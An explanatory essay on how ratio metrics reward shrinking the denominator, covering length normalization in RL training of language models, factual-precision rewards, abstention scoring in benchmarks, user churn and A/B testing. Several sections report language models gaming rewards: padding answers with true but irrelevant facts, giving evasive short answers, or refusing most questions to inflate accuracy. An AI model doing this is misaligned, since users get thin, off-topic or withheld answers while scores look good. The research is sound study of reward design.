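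Long answers can also reduce accuracy even when the divisor isn't what made them long. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's divisor and no length penalty. It averaged more than 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and got 19.5 percent right. When trained with a suitable penalty, it averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7 percent right. In their models with the longest answers, the most common answer to a question was right more often, but individual attempts differed from it more often. Correcting the divisor removes one source of needless length, but engineers may still want to discourage length directly.

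### When dividing by length removes a bias

Dividing by length can be the correction in another kind of training, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one to the other. DPO gives each answer an implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a fixed reference model. Training widens the gap between the preferred answer's reward and the other's.

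The logarithm is a sum over tokens. If every token contributes 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 1 and one of 1,000 tokens gets 10, a difference due only to length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on training a small model, therefore divides each answer's reward by its number of tokens, which gives both answers a reward of 0.01.

In standard DPO, the answers come from a dataset that exists before training starts, so the policy can't change their length, L. This removes the feedback that makes dividing by L harmful in GRPO, where each update changes the model that generates the next batch of answers.

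Dividing by length does not always improve results. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added the division to its own version of DPO and found significantly worse scores on two of three benchmarks. This may be partly because the division also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model, so a fair comparison may require adjusting other settings.

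### Episode length when rewards add up

Adding up rewards without dividing also causes a problem when an agent earns or loses something at every step. Shen and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning normally judges an episode by the sum of its rewards and assigns zero value to everything after it ends. An agent with negative rewards ahead can therefore gain by ending the episode early, and one with positive rewards ahead can gain by prolonging it.

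Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and gets 10 points for reaching a goal 15 steps away. Reaching the goal scores −5. If the robot can end the episode after one step by driving off a ledge, it should, because that scores −1. If it instead gains 1 point per step, reaching the goal scores 25, but circling for 100 steps scores 100.

Dividing by the number of steps would give the right ranking in both cases. Reaching the goal would score −0.33 per step in one case, compared with −1 for the ledge, and 1.67 in the other, compared with 1 for circling. But dividing would bring back the incentive to pad a failure with empty steps.

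The usual correction, which predates the training of language models by these methods, is to count the same number of steps in every episode and keep scoring after the agent has stopped. Reinforcement learning calls the agent's final state an absorbing state, because the agent can't leave it. Suppose we count 100 steps. If the robot keeps losing 1 point per step after falling off the ledge but loses nothing after reaching the goal, falling scores −100 and reaching the goal scores −5. When rewards are positive and the robot keeps gaining 1 point per step after reaching the goal, reaching the goal scores 110 and circling scores 100. Fixing the number of steps is like fixing a cohort of people. Both require a decision about what to record after an agent stops or a person leaves.

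Designers also have to distinguish a real ending from a time limit. Shen and colleagues explain that when training cuts an episode short, the algorithm should add an estimate of the rewards the agent would still have received, instead of the zero it would add after a real ending.

Training on mathematics with a single reward at the end avoids the problem, because extra tokens carry no reward or penalty of their own. A length penalty brings the problem back. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. If 4,000 tokens of work would give the model a 1 in 20 chance of solving a hard question, the attempt adds only 0.05 to the reward on average and subtracts 0.4, so the model does better by giving up at once.

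Nohara and colleagues tested one penalty that reduces this problem by multiplying the penalty per token by the model's success rate on the question, or by 1/G if that is higher. With groups of 16 (G = 16), the penalty for the same attempt is only 0.025, so the attempt is worthwhile. Another penalizes length only in right answers, so the model gains nothing by giving up early, but long wrong answers again go unpenalized.

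## Factual precision and the choice to answer

A language model also controls how many factual claims its answer contains, so a truthfulness score that divides by this number can rise when the model makes fewer claims. Researchers usually score a long answer in three steps. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search finds evidence about each one, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it. If F of the T claims have support, the answer's factual precision is F/T.

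Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, so an answer with one safe claim can score as well as an answer with fifty correct ones. By the marginal-versus-average rule, adding a claim raises expected precision only if its chance of being true is higher than the precision of the answer so far. If 90 percent of an answer's claims are true, adding one that is 80 percent likely to be true lowers the expected score, even though many readers would want to know the extra claim.

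### Precision as a training reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Meta, used this kind of score to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Earlier projects had mostly used such scores to prepare training data in advance, because checking one answer could take minutes. Chen and colleagues cut the time from about two minutes to under five seconds, which let them score answers during reinforcement learning. They used the version of GRPO without the length divisor, so that divisor can't explain changes in the length of the model's answers.

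They observed that a model could raise its score without giving better answers, either by writing shorter, less detailed answers or by stating facts that were true but irrelevant. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail. In the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

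Their reward therefore has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The first term is a slightly altered precision. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The third rewards relevance through W, which is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. With λ at 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims in a long answer adds about 0.07, the same as raising precision by about 7 points. With λ at 0.01, it adds the equivalent of less than 1 point.

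Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but this also changes the incentive. One correct claim out of one now scores 0.5, while 50 out of 50 score 0.98. The extra 1 has the same effect as adding one false claim to every answer. If F of an answer's T claims are correct, a new claim raises the expected score when its chance of being true is above F/(T + 1). After a single correct claim, that threshold is 50 percent instead of 100. After 45 correct claims out of 50, it is 88 percent instead of 90. The change therefore discourages very short answers but makes little difference to long ones.

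### Which hack remained

Chen and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of the three terms and tested it on six sets of fact-seeking questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
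| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision term alone didn't make answers less detailed. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, and the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 only because the model made 12 fewer unsupported claims, which was the purpose of the reward. The win rate still fell to 43.5 percent, so the model was still hacking the reward by including irrelevant material. Rewarding detail as well made the problem worse. The model with the highest precision in the table also had the lowest win rate, and Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but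 less relevant.

The marginal-versus-average rule suggests why precision and detail could rise together. When fewer than half of a model's claims have support, adding any claim that is more likely true than not raises the ratio. As the model becomes more accurate, a claim must be more likely true to raise the ratio, so the incentive to leave things out should grow. The experiment can't test this because it used only one fairly weak model.

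Detail did fall at an earlier stage, the supervised fine-tuning that preceded reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had the original model write ten answers to each question, then trained it to imitate the most precise one. This raised precision from 45.0 to 55.9 percent but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Picking the most precise answer favours short ones partly because they are more likely to be error-free by chance. If each claim has an even chance of being true, an answer with two claims is error-free one time in four, and an answer with 20 claims about one time in a million.

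They also tried DPO, using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10 percent. That kept the detail (25.7 supported claims) and raised precision to 67.8 percent, but the win rate dropped to 37.8 percent. In this experiment, controlling length didn't keep the answers relevant, but the relevance term did. Language models did all the judging, and no human checked the results.

### Brief answers under an all-or-nothing reward

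Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* that their models learned an "evasive strategy" of avoiding errors by saying little, a hack that Chen and colleagues' ablation didn't show. The main reward for long answers was 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties. This all-or-nothing reward penalizes length more than a ratio does. If each claim is 90 percent likely to be true and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has no errors 59 percent of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12 percent of the time.

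They trained two models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, and tested them on questions about a supplied document (Facts Grounding) and on open questions (FActScore and LongFact). The last column shows the number of correct claims per answer, which is the number of claims per answer multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
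| MiMo, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% → 94% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo, FActScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen, FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Precision rose in all six cases, and the number of correct claims fell in five. The exception was one of the two cases where the original model was mostly wrong, which fits the idea that accurate models gain more from leaving things out. Some of the decline in correct claims came from outright refusals. Human evaluators found that Qwen refused about 30 percent of the FActScore questions and MiMo about 20 percent.

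The reward already included a penalty of up to 0.2 for thin answers, so going from a bare answer to a rich one was worth the risk only if it lowered the chance of a flawless answer by less than 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. In one, a judge compared the new answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized the original model's many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. Answers got longer, but accuracy on all three tests was the lowest of any version, which seems predictable because false claims counted as much as true ones.

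They also tried F/T in place of the all-or-nothing score and found slightly higher precision. So most of their evidence of evasion comes from a harsher reward than the one Chen and colleagues used, and the two studies don't contradict each other.

### A reproduction with smaller gains

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated five published methods for making models more truthful, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Their results for that method were much weaker:

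| Test | Precision | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Chen and colleagues | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 |
| Biographies, Amatya and colleagues | 35.8% → 36.9% | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact, Chen and colleagues | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact, Amatya and colleagues | 61.9% → 64.7% | 20.0 → 18.1 |

This doesn't refute the original result. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about 11 percent as many as the original, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly moved during training, so the model had barely begun to optimise it.

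For the same reason, the fall in detail is poor evidence that a precision reward makes models say less. On a second set of tests, supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 10.3 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 10.1 after reinforcement learning. On Alpaca-Fact, supported claims fell from 19.8 to 17.1, then rose to 17.6. Nearly all of the loss came from fine-tuning on the most precise answers, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

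The reproduction gives mixed evidence on whether the reward leads to irrelevant claims. The reward rises with the number of true but off-topic claims in a biography, so there is an incentive to include them. Such claims appeared in 36 percent of this method's biographies, but that is at the bottom of the 36 to 46 percent range for methods that write long answers, so we can't attribute them to the reward.

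FAITH, another of the five methods, shows how misleading precision can be. It was trained on short answers, and it replied to requests for a biography with about one sentence, containing 0.4 supported claims on average. Yet its precision on biographies was 37 percent, the highest of all the methods, compared with 35 percent for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, most of its answers contained no checkable claim. Amatya and colleagues gave those answers a precision of zero, which brought FAITH's overall precision to 10 percent. Excluding those answers would have raised it to 78 percent.

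The labels are uncertain too. A true claim counts as false if the search finds no evidence for it, so a model can gain by sticking to well-documented facts. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. Using the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of a web search lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, a bigger change than any of the training methods produced.

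### A list of facts that the answer should contain

Precision includes no penalty for facts that the model leaves out. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper from Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues address this by fixing a list of facts for each question before training. They sample eight answers from the original model, extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia and keep the important ones that it supports. During training, an answer's recall is the share of the listed facts that it states correctly, so a skipped fact still counts in the denominator.

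Suppose the list has ten facts. A cautious answer states three of them correctly and skips the rest, while a fuller one gets eight right and two wrong. The cautious answer has higher precision on the listed facts (100 percent against 80) but lower recall (30 percent against 80). If precision gets two thirds of the weight and recall one third, the fuller answer scores slightly higher, at 0.80 against 0.77.

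Li and colleagues report that rewards based on precision alone consistently lowered recall, and that their method achieved the best balance between the two. A fixed list also gives no credit for most irrelevant facts. But the list contains only what the original model produced in eight attempts, so recall can't reward anything new the model learns. A separate term scores the truth of all the claims in the answer, including those not on the list. That term is again an average over claims, so a model can raise it by dropping the doubtful ones.

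### Accuracy on attempted questions

Short questions raise the same issue in a simpler form, because the model either answers or declines. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 60 percent chance on each of 30, and a 10 percent chance on each of the other 30. In the last two columns, a right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty.

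| Questions attempted | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on all | Accuracy on attempted | Charge of 1 | Charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 59 | 41 | 59% | 59% | 18 | −64 |
| The easiest 70 | 56 | 14 | 56% | 80% | 42 | 14 |
| The easiest 40 | 38 | 2 | 38% | 95% | 36 | 32 |

A model maximizes its accuracy on all questions by answering every one, even when it has to guess. If only attempted questions count, it can raise its accuracy by declining all but the easiest, and could raise it further by answering only the one question where its confidence is highest.

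Amatya and colleagues found a clear case of the second problem in KnowRL, a method that rewards models for declining to answer when they don't know. Its published model had raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 1.92 to 4.56 percent. They confirmed the gain on 500 of the questions, where accuracy rose from 2.00 to 5.71 percent. But the score leaves out refusals, which had gone from 10 to 93 percent of the questions, and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

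### The charge that sets a threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

To make declining worthwhile, a test can charge c for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

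p − c(1 − p)

Declining scores 0, so answering pays when p is above c/(1 + c). To put this threshold at a chosen confidence t, set c/(1 + c) equal to t and solve for c:

c = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a confidence threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but under their own formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. In the table, the model does best with a penalty of 1 by answering the 70 questions on which it is at least 60 percent confident, and with a penalty of 3 by answering only the easiest 40.

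This is another case of a fixed penalty on the denominator. If the model attempts A questions and gets R right, its total score is (R − tA)/(1 − t), so each attempt deducts the equivalent of t correct answers. Because t doesn't depend on the model's record, if t is 75 percent, a model that is right 95 percent of the time still raises its expected score by attempting a question on which it is 80 percent confident.

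The rule could also apply to each claim in a long answer, with 1 point for a true claim and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a false one. That would remove the incentive to leave out a true claim merely because it is less certain than the others. But irrelevant claims would still earn points. Fifty true facts about immigration law would earn 50, whatever the question, so the score would still need something like Chen and colleagues' relevance term or a fixed list.

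Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the instructions. No single model can be best at every unstated threshold unless it is always right, because a cautious model scores higher when the penalty for errors is large and a bold one scores higher when it is small. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can adapt to each. They return to the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), calling tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. They suggest converting existing tests instead of writing new hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards.

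### Training models to decline

Several training methods already use such a penalty, sometimes without stating the threshold it implies. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's confidence is above two thirds. If a model gets 2 percent of SimpleQA right, this reward favours declining nearly every question, and the accuracy score is misleading.

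However, the penalty alone doesn't determine what a model learns. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs with KnowRL's reward, the model ended up declining at least 97 percent of the training questions. With a preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning and a lower learning rate, it declined about 0.2 percent. They traced the difference to these training settings.

Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer to a short question, 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at only 10 percent. Even so, MiMo's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 51.1 to 14.2 percent of the questions, while its right answers rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2 percent. The low threshold was enough because the model had almost no chance of answering most of these questions correctly. In a separate test, however, the model's caution depended on the prompt.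 The researchers told the model in half of its training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model never declined an unanswerable question.

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains a model for one confidence threshold. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the TruthRL method uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method, RLEC, allows finer control of the confidence target and largely preserved the models' general abilities in experiments.

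Some models can follow a stated threshold without such training, but imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. With no stated threshold, the model tended to decline to answer when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. When the instructions gave a threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. A 1-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

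### How current benchmarks treat declining

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four others: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. It adds that the problem spreads when developers also train on a benchmark's questions, because the model then learns from the same scores.

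Some newer tests count refusals separately. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8 percent of its subjects correctly, but Llama described 30.0 percent incorrectly and Gemma 58.7 percent, because Llama declined far more often. A plain accuracy score would rank them equal, whereas with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, Llama scores about 9 points per 100 subjects and Gemma about −20. Models can also decline too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

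*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80 percent. It doesn't disclose this penalty to the products, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. A low score can therefore mean that a developer chose a lower confidence threshold, rather than that the product's confidence is poorly calibrated.

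The evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses a charge of 1. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines its index as

100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions)

All questions stay in the denominator, so a model that declines everything scores 0. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger.

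The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't get right. This denominator shrinks as a model learns. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20 percent. If it learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 50 percent, even though it still gets 10 wrong. A model can lower the rate just by declining more often. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost everything it didn't know.

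We can use the published figures to work out how two leading models would compare under other penalties for wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right and has an index of 46, so it got about 22 percent wrong.

| Score | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
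|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | about 59 | 68 |
| Charge of 1 (threshold 50%) | 54 | 46 |
| Charge of 3 (threshold 75%) | about 45 | about 2 |

Claude ranks higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Gemini overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35 percent. Someone who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer Claude because it gets more of them right, while someone who has to rely on the answers would do better with Gemini.

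## Per-user averages when users can leave

An online service can raise its averages by losing the people it serves badly, just as a model can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions. As in the average view, revenue and satisfaction per active user rise when anyone below the average leaves. Error per user falls when anyone above the average leaves. Philosophers include the dead in the average, but companies usually exclude people who close their accounts. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) points out that averaging over subscribers alone ignores the users whom a system serves poorly.

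### Revenue per user at Airtel

In late 2018 the Indian phone company Bharti Airtel cut off customers on plans of less than 35 rupees a month. BloombergQuint reported that revenue per user then rose 4 percent to 104 rupees, the biggest jump in 23 quarters. Meanwhile, the number of users fell from 332 million to 284 million, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel 4G Subscriber Base Increased to 77 Million*.

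If the departing customers had paid nothing and everyone else had paid the same as before, revenue per user would have risen from 100 rupees to about 117. Business Today reported 118 for December, calculated on that month's subscriber base. The smaller denominator could account for almost all of the rise, but Airtel's finance chief also credited a price increase, so we can't be sure how much each contributed.

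Total revenue rose slightly, so the cut may well have been good business. The people who lost their connections had mostly used them to receive calls. An official quoted in Zee Business' *Minimum recharge plan fallout* said the company had also redefined "customer" to count only people who paid for its services.

### Training on average loss

Airtel chose to cut these customers off, but a service can also lose a group without anyone intending it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that repeatedly retrains on its current users to minimise their average loss. The number of users in each group changes according to

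next round's users = current users × ν(R) + b

where R is the group's average loss, ν(R) is the share who stay at that loss, and b is the number of newcomers.

In one of the paper's examples, the model gives everyone the same number, θ. Group A wants −1, group B wants 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the number they want. The θ with the lowest average loss is the average of what current users want. Suppose 100 newcomers join each group every round, and a share e^(−R) of the group's existing users stay, where R is their loss. If the groups are equal, θ is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and each group settles at about 158 users. But any imbalance grows. The table starts with 180 users in A and 140 in B.

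| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 140 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 236 | 124 | 0.48 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 439 | 109 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 |

The average loss falls by a third while group B's loss doubles. Newcomers keep B from disappearing, but by round 20 only 8 percent of its users stay for another round, down from 28 percent at the start. If the two groups had equal weight throughout, as in a fixed cohort, the average loss would rise from 1.02 to 1.36.

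Switching from an average to a total wouldn't protect group B in this example, because the service grows by specialising in A. It has 548 users by round 20, compared with about 316 if θ stayed at 0.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that could serve two groups of 1,000 users equally well. On most runs, random fluctuations were enough to make one group's accuracy drop rapidly after about 300 rounds.

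### Bounding the worst group's loss

Their proposed fix, distributionally robust optimization, minimises the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the users within a set limit. If every group makes up at least a known share of users, engineers can set the limit wide enough to allow all the weight to go to any one group. That highest average loss is then an upper bound on every group's loss, and finding it doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In practice, training ignores examples whose loss is below a cutoff η and minimises the average of (loss − η)² for the rest.

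In the simulation, this kept the minority's accuracy at about 80 percent. But in the two-group example, protecting B means keeping θ near 0, which gives an average loss of 1 instead of 0.64. A team judged on average loss would see that as a step backwards. The method also can't distinguish a badly served minority from noisy or malicious data, since both produce high losses.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Paid workers retyped tweets using one of the systems, rated the system from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. For the minority dialect, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 under ordinary training to 4.0, and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent. Both measures fell only slightly for the majority dialect.

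These figures combine 1,000 survey responses with simulated dynamics, because a full online experiment would have cost too much. The workers also typed tweets the researchers assigned, not their own. So the study is reasonable evidence that the training method affects how well a system serves each dialect, but weak evidence about how many people would leave.

### Models with competing services

Specialisation may be good for users who can choose between services. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) prove in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* that when several services retrain on their own users, the stable outcomes are those in which each group uses a single service. In the two-group example, one service could offer −1 and the other 1, and nobody would have any loss. They find that more services generally lead to better outcomes, although their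 model doesn't allow more services than groups.

Competition can also make services overspecialise, so that each is good for its existing users and poor for everyone else. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proves that a common form of training converges to this outcome, and proposes that each service probe its competitors' models to counteract it.

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal et al., 2026) returns to a single service and derives a threshold for the favoured group's share of the population, above which the other group eventually stops coming altogether. In the main simulation, the threshold is 35 percent. The other group disappears when the favoured group makes up 50 percent of the population, but both stay when it makes up 25 percent. The threshold also changes as people come and go. In one run, both groups used the service more at first, but then the other group's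 use fell until it left, so early retention figures can be misleading.

The problem may not show up in the total number of users either. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 1,000 users split almost equally between two groups. Users in one group have a 40 percent chance of getting a recommendation, and users in the other have a 50 percent chance. Those who get none leave and are immediately replaced by new users, who are more likely to come from whichever group is larger. The total stays at 1,000 while the better-served group takes over.

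### What researchers have measured on real platforms

There is much less evidence from deployed services. Shashidhar and colleagues analyzed logs of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items went 30 days without any activity, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones.

That is a large difference, and it fits the model, but people with niche tastes may leave for other reasons, such as a catalogue with too little that they like. The researchers then fitted their model to the logs and simulated 100,000 steps, by which point the niche group had dropped out. They measured only the difference in departures. They also tested their remedy, equalising error rates between the groups, in simulation but not on the platform.

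*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction, from a ride-sharing platform. It examines whether a disparity between minority and other drivers shrank because some minority drivers had quit. The researchers checked drivers' profiles again in December 2018 and treated anyone with no new reviews as having left. New drivers left more often than established ones, but the researchers found no evidence that new minority drivers left more often than other new drivers. Minority drivers overall were slightly more likely to stay. Drivers may depend on the income, so this is weak evidence about music listeners, but it does show that a disadvantaged group won't necessarily leave.

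### Learners that change their own inputs

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, training fits the current users, and group B's departures are a side effect that training does not reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two small tests to study when a learner will change its users or inputs because the change lowers its error.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them stops the other from varying at the next step, which makes that other number easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent predicted close to zero and passed.

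Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of error but selected learners with population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the test. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier task later on, so it scored well and the procedure copied it.

In the other test, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm passed. It often failed when they added population-based training, or a second reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the first according to its reward over several rounds.

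Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, could fail even without an outer procedure. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it often also received the reward for having cooperated before and wrongly credited that reward to its current action.

They also simulated a news recommender whose readers come back more often if they like the top article. The mix of readers typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Population-based training improved accuracy and made the mix change faster. The researchers built the readers' response into the simulator, so the result shows which training methods exploit it but not how strongly real readers respond.

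The proposed remedy moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its copy, another benefits. It largely worked in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

### Product changes that alter the count

Online experiments provide better measurements, because companies assign users to versions at random. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, describe several cases at Microsoft in which a change to the product also changed a denominator. Here are two from the MSN homepage:

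| Change | Denominator | Numerator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links open in a new tab | Homepage loads down 7.8% | Total loading time down about 0.1% | Average loading time up 8.3% |
| A module moves up the page | Times displayed up 200% | Clicks up 74% | Click rate down 40% |

Nearly all of the homepage's apparent slowdown came from the new tabs removing fast loads from the average. People no longer had to press the back button to return to the homepage, and those reloads had been fast because the browser had stored the page. The table's figure for total loading time, which follows from the other two figures if the groups were the same size, barely changed.

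The module's click rate fell because the extra displays got fewer clicks each than the original ones, as the marginal-versus-average rule predicts. The click rate for the whole page stayed flat and revenue rose, so the change was a success. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numerator and denominator alongside the ratio. A linearised metric for the module, calculated as clicks minus the control group's click rate times displays, would also have fallen and wrongly suggested that the change was harmful.

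Gaining users can also make an average look worse. Zacharias, in *Page Weight Matters*, describes cutting a YouTube page to 98 kilobytes and finding that average loading time had gone up. Harries (2022), in *Page weight matters*, recounts that the old page was about 1.2 megabytes, and that the lighter one brought in people with slow connections, in places such as Southeast Asia, Africa and Siberia, who couldn't load the old one. Like the sixth user of the five-user service, they benefited from joining but made the average worse.

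### Sample ratio mismatch

If a company assigns half its users to each version, about half of the users in the results should come from each. A difference too large to be chance is called a sample ratio mismatch, and it usually means that some kinds of users are missing from one side. Analysts test for it by comparing the actual counts with the expected ones:

χ² = Σ (actual − expected)²/expected

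Suppose 50.7 percent of users are in one group. With 1,000 users, χ² is about 0.2, which is unremarkable. With 100,000 users it is 19.6, which would happen by chance only about once in 100,000 experiments. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* flags a mismatch when this probability is below 0.0005 and reports that about 6 percent of the company's experiments have one.

In one of them, MSN increased the number of cards in a carousel from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. Some people had used the new version so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them. After the team fixed the filter, the result reversed.

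Checking the overall number of users isn't enough when a metric covers only some of them. *How to Measure Your App* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at Snap that changed the volume of notifications. The change shouldn't have affected the app's performance, yet one performance metric changed significantly. The metric had values for 67.79 percent of users in the treatment group and 68.24 percent in the control group. These shares differed because notifications affect who opens the app. Snap can't fix this by recording a delay of zero for people who never opened the app, since that would count as perfect performance.

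Xie and colleagues therefore filled in the missing values at random from users in the same experimental group with similar devices and past activity. This removed the false result, as did reweighting the users to make the two groups comparable. In another experiment, neither method removed the false result. The problem is fairly common. Of 61 experiments that had changed how often people used Snapchat, more than a fifth had a mismatch in most of the 11 performance metrics the researchers checked.

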